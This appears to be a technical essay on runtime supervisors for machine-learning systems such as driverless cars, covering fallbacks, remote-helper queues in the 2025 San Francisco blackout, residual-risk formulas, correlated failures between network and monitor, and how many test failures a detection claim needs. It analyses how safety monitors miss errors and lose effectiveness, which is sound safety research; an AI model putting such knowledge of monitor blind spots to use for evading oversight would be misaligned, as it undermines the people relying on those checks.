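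The other reply is that a supervisor that raises too many alarms won't keep its detection rate once people have to respond to them. In the first row of the table, the 5% setting is better only if someone acts on the alarms. Suppose operators respond to every alarm at the 1% setting but tire of the alarms at the 5% setting and ignore correct and false ones equally often. If they respond to fewer than about 77% of the alarms at the 5% setting, it does more harm overall than the 1% setting. If they switch the supervisor off, its detection rate drops to zero.

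## What happens after an input is rejected

The harm figures in the last section hold only if the fallback works in time to prevent a crash after every correct alarm. If SelfOracle's fallback worked after only half of the correct alarms, the expected harm at the 5% setting would rise from 2,760 to 6,610 units per 10,000 windows, because a failure that is detected but not prevented does as much harm as a missed one.

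The table compares six fallbacks.

| Fallback | Time needed | What limits it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | 2–7 seconds of braking from 30–60 mph | A safe place to stop | The vehicle blocks a lane or another vehicle hits it |
| Simpler controller | Almost none for the switch itself | The situations it can handle | The switch comes too late |
| Another image or measurement | From one camera frame to however long a person takes | Whether the cause is temporary | The new input has the same fault |
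| Driver | Several seconds | The driver's attention | The driver reacts late or wrongly |
| Remote human | Several seconds, plus any queue | The number of helpers | The answer is wrong or comes too late |
| Larger model | One more prediction, plus any transmission | Cost and connection | The larger model is confidently wrong |

### Stopping

Engineers call the goal of a safe stop a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles, defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the vehicle should stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry's standard definition should require a minimum level of safety. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a lane of moving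 traffic where a human driver would not is arguably still relying on a person to complete its fallback.

On a motorway, a car should reach the shoulder before it stops. It has to find the shoulder and check for traffic, perhaps with the same cameras and networks whose output the supervisor has just rejected. The developer therefore needs a second way to perceive the road, or a supervisor that gives a warning while some of the network's output is still reliable.

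Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that if a truck's request for help goes unanswered, the truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a tool for cars that have already stopped in the lane beside the shoulder. A remote specialist can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, or about ten metres in 11 seconds, with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

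A fallback also needs some part of the system to keep working. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.ai test car whose driving system shut itself down because of an insignificant rounding error. Because nothing took over driving after this false alarm, the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

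Stopping does not always end the danger either. The same paper describes a Cruise car that hit a pedestrian in 2023 after another driver had knocked her into its path. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet.

### Simpler controllers and second tries

A simpler controller can take over at once, and engineers can check it by conventional means, like the "safe track" in the earliest proposals for supervisors. But it can only rescue the vehicle from some situations. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph and its backup controller can only brake, at 7 m/s², so it needs about 51 metres to stop. If the supervisor rejects the network's output when an obstacle is 40 metres away, the car will hit the obstacle at about 28 mph, even if the backup works perfectly. The supervisor must therefore act while the backup can still bring the vehicle to safety.

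An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but it can abandon the landing and climb away if the supervisor rejects the network's runway detections. The controller for this manoeuvre can use other instruments, so it does not depend on a view of the runway. The manoeuvre requires height, because an airliner on a normal approach is descending at about 4 metres per second.

Climbing away only postpones the landing, and the aircraft has limited fuel. Doing so after a single rejected image would also make little sense, because Dario and colleagues' three monitors together rejected 40.8% of ordinary runway images. If rejections were independent, the chance of ten accepted images in a row would be about 0.5%, and the aircraft would almost never land.

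The system could instead wait for another image. This works well if the cause is temporary, such as a flash of glare, but not if haze or a dirty lens affects every image. Retrying can also weaken the supervisor. Suppose the network keeps mistaking a road for the runway, and the supervisor has an independent 80% chance of flagging each attempt. If the system tries up to five images and uses the first accepted answer, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of using a wrong one, compared with 20% for a single attempt. A developer should limit the number of tries or require several accepted answers that agree.

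Some robots can try again without a new image, because their models produce a different movement each time they run. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) combines this with a pause. Before each movement, its supervisor calculates a Mahalanobis surprise score and can pause the robot if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the model proposes several movements. A second, trained score predicts how far each one is from what an expert would do, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest score.

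The second score has no threshold, so the robot always carries out one of the proposals, even if all of them are bad. Pausing can also cause harm, for example when the arm is pouring hot water.

### Handing over to a driver

In driving simulators, people commonly need two or three seconds to take back control after a request, and some need ten or more. Grewal and colleagues tested supervisors that gave one to three seconds of warning, and all of them detected fewer failures at three seconds than at one. The most reliable warnings therefore come too late for most drivers. Even with three seconds of warning, a driver who takes two and a half seconds to grasp the wheel has half a second left to steer.

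The alert in the Tempe crash came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react, and repeated false alarms can slow drivers' responses further. Handing control to the driver therefore suits problems the system can foresee well in advance, such as an approaching snowstorm, rather than a sudden mistake by the network. Until the driver takes over, the car needs another fallback, such as slowing down.

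One advantage of drivers over remote helpers is that each car has its own driver, so a problem that affects a thousand cars at once does not create a queue.

### Asking a remote human

At most companies, remote helpers answer a question or suggest a path rather than steer, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice. In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". Sending a signal one way takes about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from the Philippines, so most of the delay is probably the person's thinking time. A car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in five seconds. Waymo says it does not design these requests for avoiding collisions.

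The letter also says that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers, which suggests that much of the uncertainty goes away as the scene changes. The frequency of requests is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose it.

Remote helpers also make mistakes. The NTSB describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote helper a query about whether the bus had active signals. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. There was no crash. The car had correctly stopped and requested help, so the error came after the escalation. Companies say their cars reject unsafe advice, but a car that requests help because it is uncertain about a scene may not be able to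 judge the answer well.

### Using a larger model

An uncertain prediction can also go to a more accurate network. Weiss and Tonella (2023), in *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks*, propose a design called BiSupervised for devices that are too small to run a large network:

1. A small network on the device makes a prediction, and the first supervisor computes its uncertainty score.
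2. If the score is below the first threshold, the system uses the prediction.
3. Otherwise, the device sends the input to a large remote network, and the second supervisor scores the new prediction.
4. If that score is below the second threshold, the system uses the remote prediction. If not, it raises a warning or returns a default answer.

Weiss and Tonella give the example of a wildlife camera. The small network can recognise an empty clearing by itself. In fog, it labels a deer as a beaver, but the first supervisor rejects that label and the remote network recognises the deer. If mud covers the lens, both supervisors reject the image, and the system warns the park's staff.

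The first threshold controls how many inputs the device sends to the remote network. Weiss and Tonella tried every possible threshold on four tasks to find the smallest share of inputs the device could send while staying about as accurate as if it sent them all.

| Task | Remote network's accuracy | Share of inputs sent for about the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 89.5% | 55% |
| Sorting reports of software issues | 82.3% | 60% |
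| ImageNet photographs | 85.2% | 60% |
| Answering questions about a text | 69.5% | 38% |

The small networks were much less accurate on their own, at 79.4% for film reviews and 67.8% for ImageNet. The design works because their errors are concentrated among the inputs with high uncertainty scores. The small network is about as accurate as the large one on the inputs it keeps.

The small and large networks together can be more accurate than the large network alone if the small one correctly answers some inputs that the large one gets wrong. On questions that all had an answer in the text, accuracy reached 72.2% when the device sent 59% of them to the large network. The results were slightly worse when Weiss and Tonella added questions that had no answer in the text.

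They also tested the full design, in which the second supervisor rejects some remote predictions. In most settings, this design matched or beat the small network with its own supervisor when supervised accuracy and acceptance rate were considered together.

The savings are measured only in remote requests and leave out the compute used by the small network. If the small model uses compute c for each input, the large one uses C, and a share r of inputs goes to the large one, the average compute per input is c + rC. This is less than always using the large model only if r is below 1 − c/C. If the small model uses a tenth as much compute as the large one and passes on 60% of inputs, remote requests fall by 40% but compute falls by only 30%. Inputs that go to the large model also take longer, because the small model processes them first.

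The remote models for the film reviews and the questions were versions of GPT-3 that are now out of date, but the experiment still shows a problem that arises whenever a language model's answer is several words long. The model gives a probability for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and multiplying these probabilities makes long answers look uncertain. For ten tokens at 0.95 each, the product is only 0.60. Weiss and Tonella instead used the lowest single probability, which would be 0.95 here. This avoids the penalty for length, but one unusual word can make a correct answer look doubtful.

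The shares in the table come from test data, and a developer must choose the threshold before deployment. A later change in conditions can raise the share of rejected inputs on every device at once. If fog covers a whole region and its cameras send 90% of their images instead of 40%, the remote service gets more than twice as many requests. A cloud service may be able to add computers within minutes, but a company cannot add trained people that fast.

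### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo has not said that an uncertainty score triggers these requests, but the arrangement works like a supervisor with a human fallback.

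According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that the first signals failed at about noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to greatly exceed their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

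Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. By the Commission's definition, they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help, though the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. Waymo says some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four successful crossings. The driving software handled most of the intersections, but the delays were long enough to disrupt the city.

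*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and others got in the way of firefighters and buses. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. As many as 64 of the stops ended only when someone came to move the car.

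Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. This may be partly because cars returning to their depots still had to get through dark intersections. The blackout had also cut power at some of Waymo's facilities.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Smith, writing just after the event, suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much longer than the shortage of helpers alone would. Photographs also showed robotaxis blocking one another. The order in which helpers answer requests matters then, because answering the second car in line doesn't help until the first has moved.

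### Why the helpers run out

A team of helpers that is large enough on ordinary days can fail in a blackout. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and each sends one request an hour on average. If a helper needs 30 seconds to answer a request, ten helpers can answer 1,200 an hour, which is more than the 800 that arrive.

If the cars' problems are unrelated, their requests are spread out over time. About 13 arrive per minute on average, and more than 25 arrive in only about one minute in 700. By the standard formula for such queues, about 17% of requests have to wait for a free helper, and those requests wait nine seconds on average.

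Then the power fails, and each car needs help at a signal once every ten minutes of driving. At first, the cars send 80 requests a minute, but the helpers can answer only 20. After ten minutes, about 380 cars are stopped.

The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no new requests. The helpers release 20 cars a minute, and each drives for ten minutes before it has to ask again, so only about 200 cars are moving. The other 600 are stopped, and each waits 30 minutes for an answer. Doubling the team to 20 helpers would still leave 400 cars stopped, each waiting ten minutes. Keeping up would take about 40 helpers, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

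Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide in February 2026 for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Outsiders don't know how often the cars request help, so they cannot tell how large a surge in requests this team could handle.

Tests of supervisors usually miss this problem because they judge each rejection separately. In the example, three-quarters of the fleet is stuck even if every request is reasonable and a human answers each one correctly. A developer who plans to use human helpers has to test how many cars would request help at the same time in a blackout, a flood or a sudden fog.

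Because all the cars are sending nearly the same question, one person could tell the whole fleet that the signals in an area are out. If each car then requested help only once an hour, as on an ordinary day, ten helpers would be enough again. The cars would still have to check each intersection for traffic themselves.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo adopted this kind of solution. It said in its filing that it can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. However, fewer requests give humans fewer chances to catch mistakes. Waymo has not published figures showing whether its cars cross dark signals as safely with fewer checks.

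At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the company had also begun to sort problems by urgency and had given its hotline staff more training. Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of helpers to cars, or to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026, which it had started drafting before the blackout. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official message (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The state can also limit the size of a company's fleet. Before running cars without a driver, a company must describe what triggers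 a request for remote help and how long the response takes.

Companies must also report when a car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, and whether this happened to several of their cars at once. But the rules count a car as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. More than 96% of Waymo's long stops during the blackout would not count, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular reports as confidential, and San Francisco is asking for access.

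Cars can also fail by driving on when they should stop. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of them had entered an active construction closure six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide. More helpers would not have prevented these incidents if the cars never detected that they needed help.

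## How much risk a supervisor removes

A fallback can't prevent harm from an error that the supervisor misses. If a network is wrong on a share e of its predictions, and the supervisor detects a share d of those errors, the share of all predictions that are wrong and still get through is

r = e(1 − d)

In its simplest form, the residual hazard that Guerin and colleagues defined is the share of predictions that are wrong and that the supervisor misses. Suppose a network is wrong 1% of the time and its supervisor detects 77% of the errors, the rate SelfOracle reached for driving failures. Then 0.23% of predictions are undetected errors, about a quarter as many as without a supervisor. The table shows results for the same network at other detection rates.

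| Detection rate | Undetected errors per 100,000 predictions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | None |
| 50% | 500 | 2-fold |
| 77% | 230 | 4-fold |
| 90% | 100 | 10-fold |
| 99% | 10 | 100-fold |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,000-fold |

Reducing risk a thousandfold requires a supervisor that misses only one error in a thousand. In the driving tests described earlier, no supervisor averaged more than 99% over a whole study.

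The formula assumes that the fallback always works and never does harm. If it fails after a share q of correct alarms, and a share h of false alarms leads to an accident that would not otherwise have happened, the remaining risk is

r = e(1 − d) + edq + (1 − e)ah

where a is the false-alarm rate. Suppose the fallback fails after 10% of correct alarms, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and 1 in 100 false alarms causes an accident. The three terms are then 0.23%, 0.077% and 0.05%, which add up to about 0.36%. The reduction shrinks from fourfold to less than threefold. With a fallback that fails one time in ten, even a perfect supervisor could not reduce the risk more than tenfold.

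### Detection rates from easy tests

The detection rate in the formula has to be the rate for the errors that this network makes in use. Many published rates are for something easier. Henriksson and colleagues proposed a standard set of tests that includes separating digits from characters of other alphabets, and a sunny motorway from a foggy one. Suppose a supervisor for the form-reading machine detects 99.9% of characters from other alphabets. If the forms contain only digits, that rate is almost useless for predicting how many of the machine's errors the supervisor will detect, because those errors are mostly badly written digits. If it detects half of them, it halves the risk, whereas a 99.9% detection rate for those errors would reduce the risk a thousandfold.

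With several kinds of error, the detection rate is a weighted average:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each w is the share of the network's errors that are of one kind, and each d is the detection rate for that kind. An easy test measures one d but none of the w's.

Some errors may be impossible to catch with any useful threshold. Henriksson and colleagues tested the highest-softmax score on a mixture of ordinary and foreign photographs and found errors even among those with the lowest scores, so the supervisor would have had to reject everything to stop all the errors.

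Errors that developers create on purpose have a similar problem. *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analyses programs that check the output of other programs. Engineers often measure such a checker by inserting artificial faults and counting how many it detects. The paper shows that the detection rate for real faults could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the rate for artificial ones. It makes an exception for hardware faults caused by radiation, because a test can use stronger radiation of the same kind to produce the same mix of faults faster. Nobody knows how to do this for mistakes in training. The deliberately faulty networks in ThirdEye's evaluation, for example, may not resemble a network with a mistake that its developer hasn't noticed.

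### When network and supervisor fail together

A network and its supervisor often use the same camera and training data, and many scores depend on the network's own features. A dirty lens can therefore cause errors in both. A gap in the training data can do the same if the network never learned the features that would distinguish an unfamiliar object from familiar ones.

Engineers have studied this problem for decades in systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Such a system fails only if both channels fail on the same input. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the probability as

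P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the channels' average failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are their failure probabilities on a particular kind of input. The covariance is positive if both channels tend to fail on the same kinds of input. Separately written programs have repeatedly done this in experiments with conventional software, because some inputs are harder for everyone.

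For a network and its supervisor, p_B is the average chance that the supervisor would miss an error. Suppose 10% of a camera's images contain glare:

| Images | Share of images | Network wrong | Errors missed | Undetected errors, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5% | 20% | 0.09% |
| Glare | 10% | 5.5% | 50% | 0.275% |
| Average or total | 100% | 1% | 23% | 0.365% |

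Multiplying the two averages gives 0.23%, as in the first example, but the true figure is 0.365%. The difference of 0.135 percentage points is the covariance. It arises because most of the network's errors are on images with glare, where the supervisor also does worst.

The formula r = e(1 − d) is still correct if d is the detection rate among actual errors, here 63.5%. When the supervisor is measured separately in each condition, the results should be weighted by how many errors occur in each condition, not by how common the condition is. Popov and Strigini warn against weighting by how common the conditions are, and add that this can err in either direction, since a supervisor might be strongest where the network is weakest.

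### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is safe, but it requires a second channel so simple that it may have no faults. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The other was hard-wired and much simpler.

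Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and let p_B now be the probability that the simple channel has any fault that could ever make it fail. The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel does.
3. The system therefore fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, and the probability of this is at most p_A × p_B.

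The multiplication is valid because perfection is a property of the whole channel and does not vary with the input. A hard input makes the complex channel more likely to fail, but it doesn't change whether the simple channel contains a fault. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

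Littlewood and Rushby add a term for causes that affect both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value, which would double the result to 2 in 100,000.

An Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 illustrates how a system and its monitor can share causes of failure. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but the computer that moved it between tanks could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could raise an alarm, but the warning system ignored that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The alarm therefore depended on a judgment about the fuel computers' health, and that judgment was wrong.

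A learned supervisor doesn't fit this argument, because a single failure in testing rules out perfection. SelfOracle's variational autoencoder missed 121 of 526 failures at its 5% setting, so its probability of being imperfect is 1, and the limit p_A × p_B is p_A. The supervisor can still be useful, but its benefit has to come from a measured detection rate. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion about machine learning in general, arguing that failures of learned models are too easy to find for anyone to expect a perfect one in a real application.

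Proving that the supervisor's code compares the score with the threshold correctly would not help much, because the score is only an indicator of error and works better on some inputs than on others. Littlewood and Rushby describe a case in which a monitor worked as specified and the fault lay in the choice of what to monitor. An Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly in 1997, and its monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

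### How a better network can make detection worse

Retraining a network changes the mix of errors it makes, which changes the supervisor's detection rate even if the supervisor stays the same. Suppose a network makes 100 errors in a test. Fog causes 90 of them, and the supervisor detects 95% of these. In the other 10, the network is confidently wrong, and the supervisor detects only 5%. The developer then retrains the network on foggy images, which removes 80 of the fog errors.

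| | Errors before | Missed before | Errors after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 90 | 4.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Confidently wrong | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Total | 100 | 14 | 20 | 10 |

The network makes 80% fewer errors, but undetected errors fall by only 29%, from 14 to 10, because the detection rate has dropped from 86% to 50%. The system is safer, but a developer who assumed that the detection rate was still 86% would expect about 3 undetected errors, fewer than a third of the true number.

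This pattern is likely wherever developers use a supervisor's rejections to decide what data to collect, because they then train the network on inputs the supervisor already catches, and the errors it misses remain.

Retraining can also introduce new errors. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a camera-based controller that guides an aircraft on a runway. After further training on its known failures, the controller failed much less often overall, but the old version was still better in some situations. If the retraining in the fog example also added five confident errors, the network would make 25 errors instead of 100, but about 15 would get past the supervisor instead of 14, so the system as a whole would be slightly worse.

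### Experiments with an improving controller

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive a car and saved five versions at successive stages of training. A separate safety monitor tracked objects ahead using lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and braked if the car came too close for its speed. The monitor used no machine learning and was the same for all five versions.

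Each version of the controller drove 2,400 simulated trips without the monitor, and each trip ended in a crash or at the destination. The researchers then replayed the same trips with the monitor's brakes active for the last two seconds before each crash. A crash therefore counts as prevented only if the monitor detected the hazard and stopped the vehicle in time. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had more training.

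| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version crashed 26–42% less often than the second without the monitor, but 4–18% more often when both ran with it. The extra training had mostly taught the controller to avoid crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and more of the remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent. Combining the fifth version's unmonitored crash rate with the monitor's results for the second version would have underestimated the accident rate by 39%.

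More training did not always make the monitored car less safe. The fifth version with the monitor was much safer than the first, which crashed 0.228 times per kilometre in ordinary traffic. Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. Their controller was immature and crashed every few kilometres even at its best. The 2,400 trips repeated only 150 routes with different traffic and random variation, so the smallest difference in the table, 0.120 against 0.125, could easily be due to chance. The replays also left out crashes caused by needless braking.

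The monitor in this experiment was independent of the network it monitored. If a supervisor instead uses the network's own softmax values or activations, retraining the network also shifts the supervisor's scores relative to the threshold, as in the film-review example.

A supervisor can also remove less risk after the vehicle changes. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tests a shield, a rule-based check that overrides a learned controller's unsafe actions. When the shield relied on outdated values for mass and braking force, collisions occurred, mostly when the true mass was high or the brakes were weak. Correcting the values eliminated the collisions across the tested range, although the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak. A developer can repair a rule like this by correcting a value, but has to measure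 a learned supervisor's detection rate again.

### How many failures a test needs

If a supervisor misses a share m of failures, the chance that it detects all of n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer needs enough failures that a supervisor with a 1% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of detecting them all:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

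A single miss raises the number considerably.

| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed if the supervisor detects all | Failures needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

Showing that a supervisor reduces risk a thousandfold requires testing it on about 3,000 failures without a miss. Even if the 265 simulated failures in Grewal and colleagues' study had all been independent and a supervisor had detected every one, they would support an upper limit of only about 1.1% on the share of failures missed.

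Failures from the same place are rarely independent. If a car leaves the track ten times at the same bend in the same fog, a supervisor that detects the first failure will probably detect the other nine. For groups of k failures whose outcomes have a correlation ρ within each group, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent failures as

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose a test has 300 failures, ten at each of 30 bends, and the correlation between failures at the same bend is 0.5. They count for about 55 independent failures, which supports a miss rate below about 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent failures would support. If the failures at each bend are all alike, they count for only 30, and the limit rises to about 10%. Testing on more tracks would help much more than running more laps of the same track.

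The failures must also be representative. Littlewood and Rushby say that a valid test must select cases with the same probabilities they have in real operation and have a reliable way to judge the results. Collecting failures this way is slow. The car in the false-alarm example failed once in eight hours, so it would need about 2,400 hours of driving to produce 299 failures. If retraining made failures five times rarer, the same test would take about 12,000 hours, and failures collected from the old network would no longer count.

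Measuring the error rate and the miss rate separately and multiplying them may take less work than measuring the rate of undetected errors directly. If a developer is 95% confident that the network's error rate is below 1%, and 95% confident that the supervisor misses fewer than 1% of those errors, then fewer than 0.01% of inputs produce an undetected error, with at least 90% confidence. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" for this kind of calculation.

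In ordinary operation, testing the network and supervisor separately saves almost no effort. A network that is wrong 1% of the time has to make about 30,000 predictions to produce 299 errors. Testing the whole system for an undetected error rate of 0.01% also takes about 30,000 predictions, with no undetected errors among them. Separate tests require less testing only if the developer can produce failures faster than they occur naturally, for example in a simulator, and then the mix of failures may not match the mix in operation. Terrosi and colleagues call the saving illusory for this reason and recommend testing the whole system after every change to the network.

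### Different sensors and different training

Engineers can reduce shared failures by making the channels different. In nuclear protection systems, one channel may measure temperature and another pressure. A car could check its camera network with radar, which fog affects less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies a similar principle to advanced AI systems. It recommends that monitoring use different techniques from training, because the monitor is meant to catch failures that training did not remove.

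Giving the monitor different sensors helps, but it does not guarantee a steady detection rate. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor, which used lidar and conventional software, prevented more than half of the crashes with every version of the controller, but that share fell by 14 to 19 percentage points between the second and fifth versions. A separate sensor removes failures that come from the camera, but some situations are hard for any sensor, such as a pedestrian who steps out too late for the car to stop.

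Training two networks differently may achieve less than it seems to. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) measured how strongly the failures of image classifiers were correlated. After other measures failed, the researchers added a training goal that rewarded networks for making different errors. The best results came at a correlation of about 0.5, and joint accuracy rose almost one percentage point from 93.5%.

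A correlation of 0.5 is still high. If two networks are each wrong on a share p of inputs and their failures have a correlation ρ, the share on which both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two networks are each wrong on 1% of inputs, both would be wrong on 0.01% of inputs if their errors were independent, but on about 0.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The second network could then catch only about half of the first one's errors, instead of 99%. On handwritten characters, the correlation fell as low as 0.07, but only among the eighth of the inputs with the highest softmax entropy. An ordinary softmax supervisor would already reject many of those inputs.

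A supervisor that compares two networks can still raise an alarm when both are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested 38 language models and found that, among groups of equally capable models, groups chosen for differences in how their models produce outputs agreed on the same wrong answer less often. The selection used only the models' outputs, so a developer could apply it to models from outside suppliers.

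A different supplier or design is, by itself, weak evidence that two systems fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran 48 programs, written by various combinations of AI agents, models and programming languages, on a million inputs. There were 429 cases of several programs failing on the same input, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if their errors had been independent. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and recommends measuring the correlation again after every update. These figures come from programs and models that do the same task, so they do not apply directly to a supervisor, which judges answers instead.

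The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested were nearly independent. Separately, they detected about 23%, 20% and 20% of the detector's errors on ordinary images. Together they detected 48%, compared with the 51% expected from independent monitors with those rates. But two of the three were hardly better than rejecting images at random, and monitors that do that are independent by definition.

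## The supervisor as evidence in a safety argument

Independence from the network's errors is only one of the things a developer has to show before a supervisor can count towards a claim that a system is safe. Such a claim needs a safety argument, which breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. An argument that relies on a supervisor has six premises:

1. The dangerous errors are ones that the score responds to.
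2. The developer measured the detection rate on failures like those in service.
3. Alarms come early enough for the fallback to work.
4. The fallback is safe, and it is available when the system needs it.
5. The supervisor's misses are not tied too closely to the network's errors.
6. All of this still holds after an update.

If any premise is false, the supervisor deserves less credit than its detection rate suggests. For example, a supervisor that detects 95% of dangerous errors prevents only about 81% of the accidents if 90% of those detections come in time and the fallback then works in 95% of cases.

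### Objections to the premises and evidence that would meet them

A supervisor can have a high average detection rate and still miss most of the cases in which the network confidently overlooks a pedestrian, so the developer needs a separate detection rate for each kind of dangerous error. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, recommend starting with a list of such errors, with separate entries for a missed pedestrian, a missed bicycle, a car mistaken for a pedestrian, and a pedestrian mistaken for a car. The developer then sets a threshold and counts how many errors of each kind the supervisor detects. Aravantinos and Schlicht think this is more promising than checking whether the uncertainty scores are correct, because nobody knows the correct score for an image.

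Showing that the test failures resemble those in service is harder, because nobody will have thought of some of the failures that matter. The most direct evidence comes from ordinary operation. The developer can run the supervisor silently while a human drives, record its decisions and have people label a sample of the network's predictions. The sample must include some randomly chosen accepted predictions. In the form-reading example, the clerk finds 40 errors by checking the 135 rejected digits, but someone would have to check some of the 865 accepted digits to learn about the 10 errors the supervisor missed.

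Error rates measured on small samples also need a margin for chance. Salvi and colleagues add one to each error rate they use as evidence. For example, if 2% of 400 images from clear daytime city streets led to a hazard, the margin at 95% confidence would be about 1.4 percentage points, and the safety argument should assume a rate of 3.4%.

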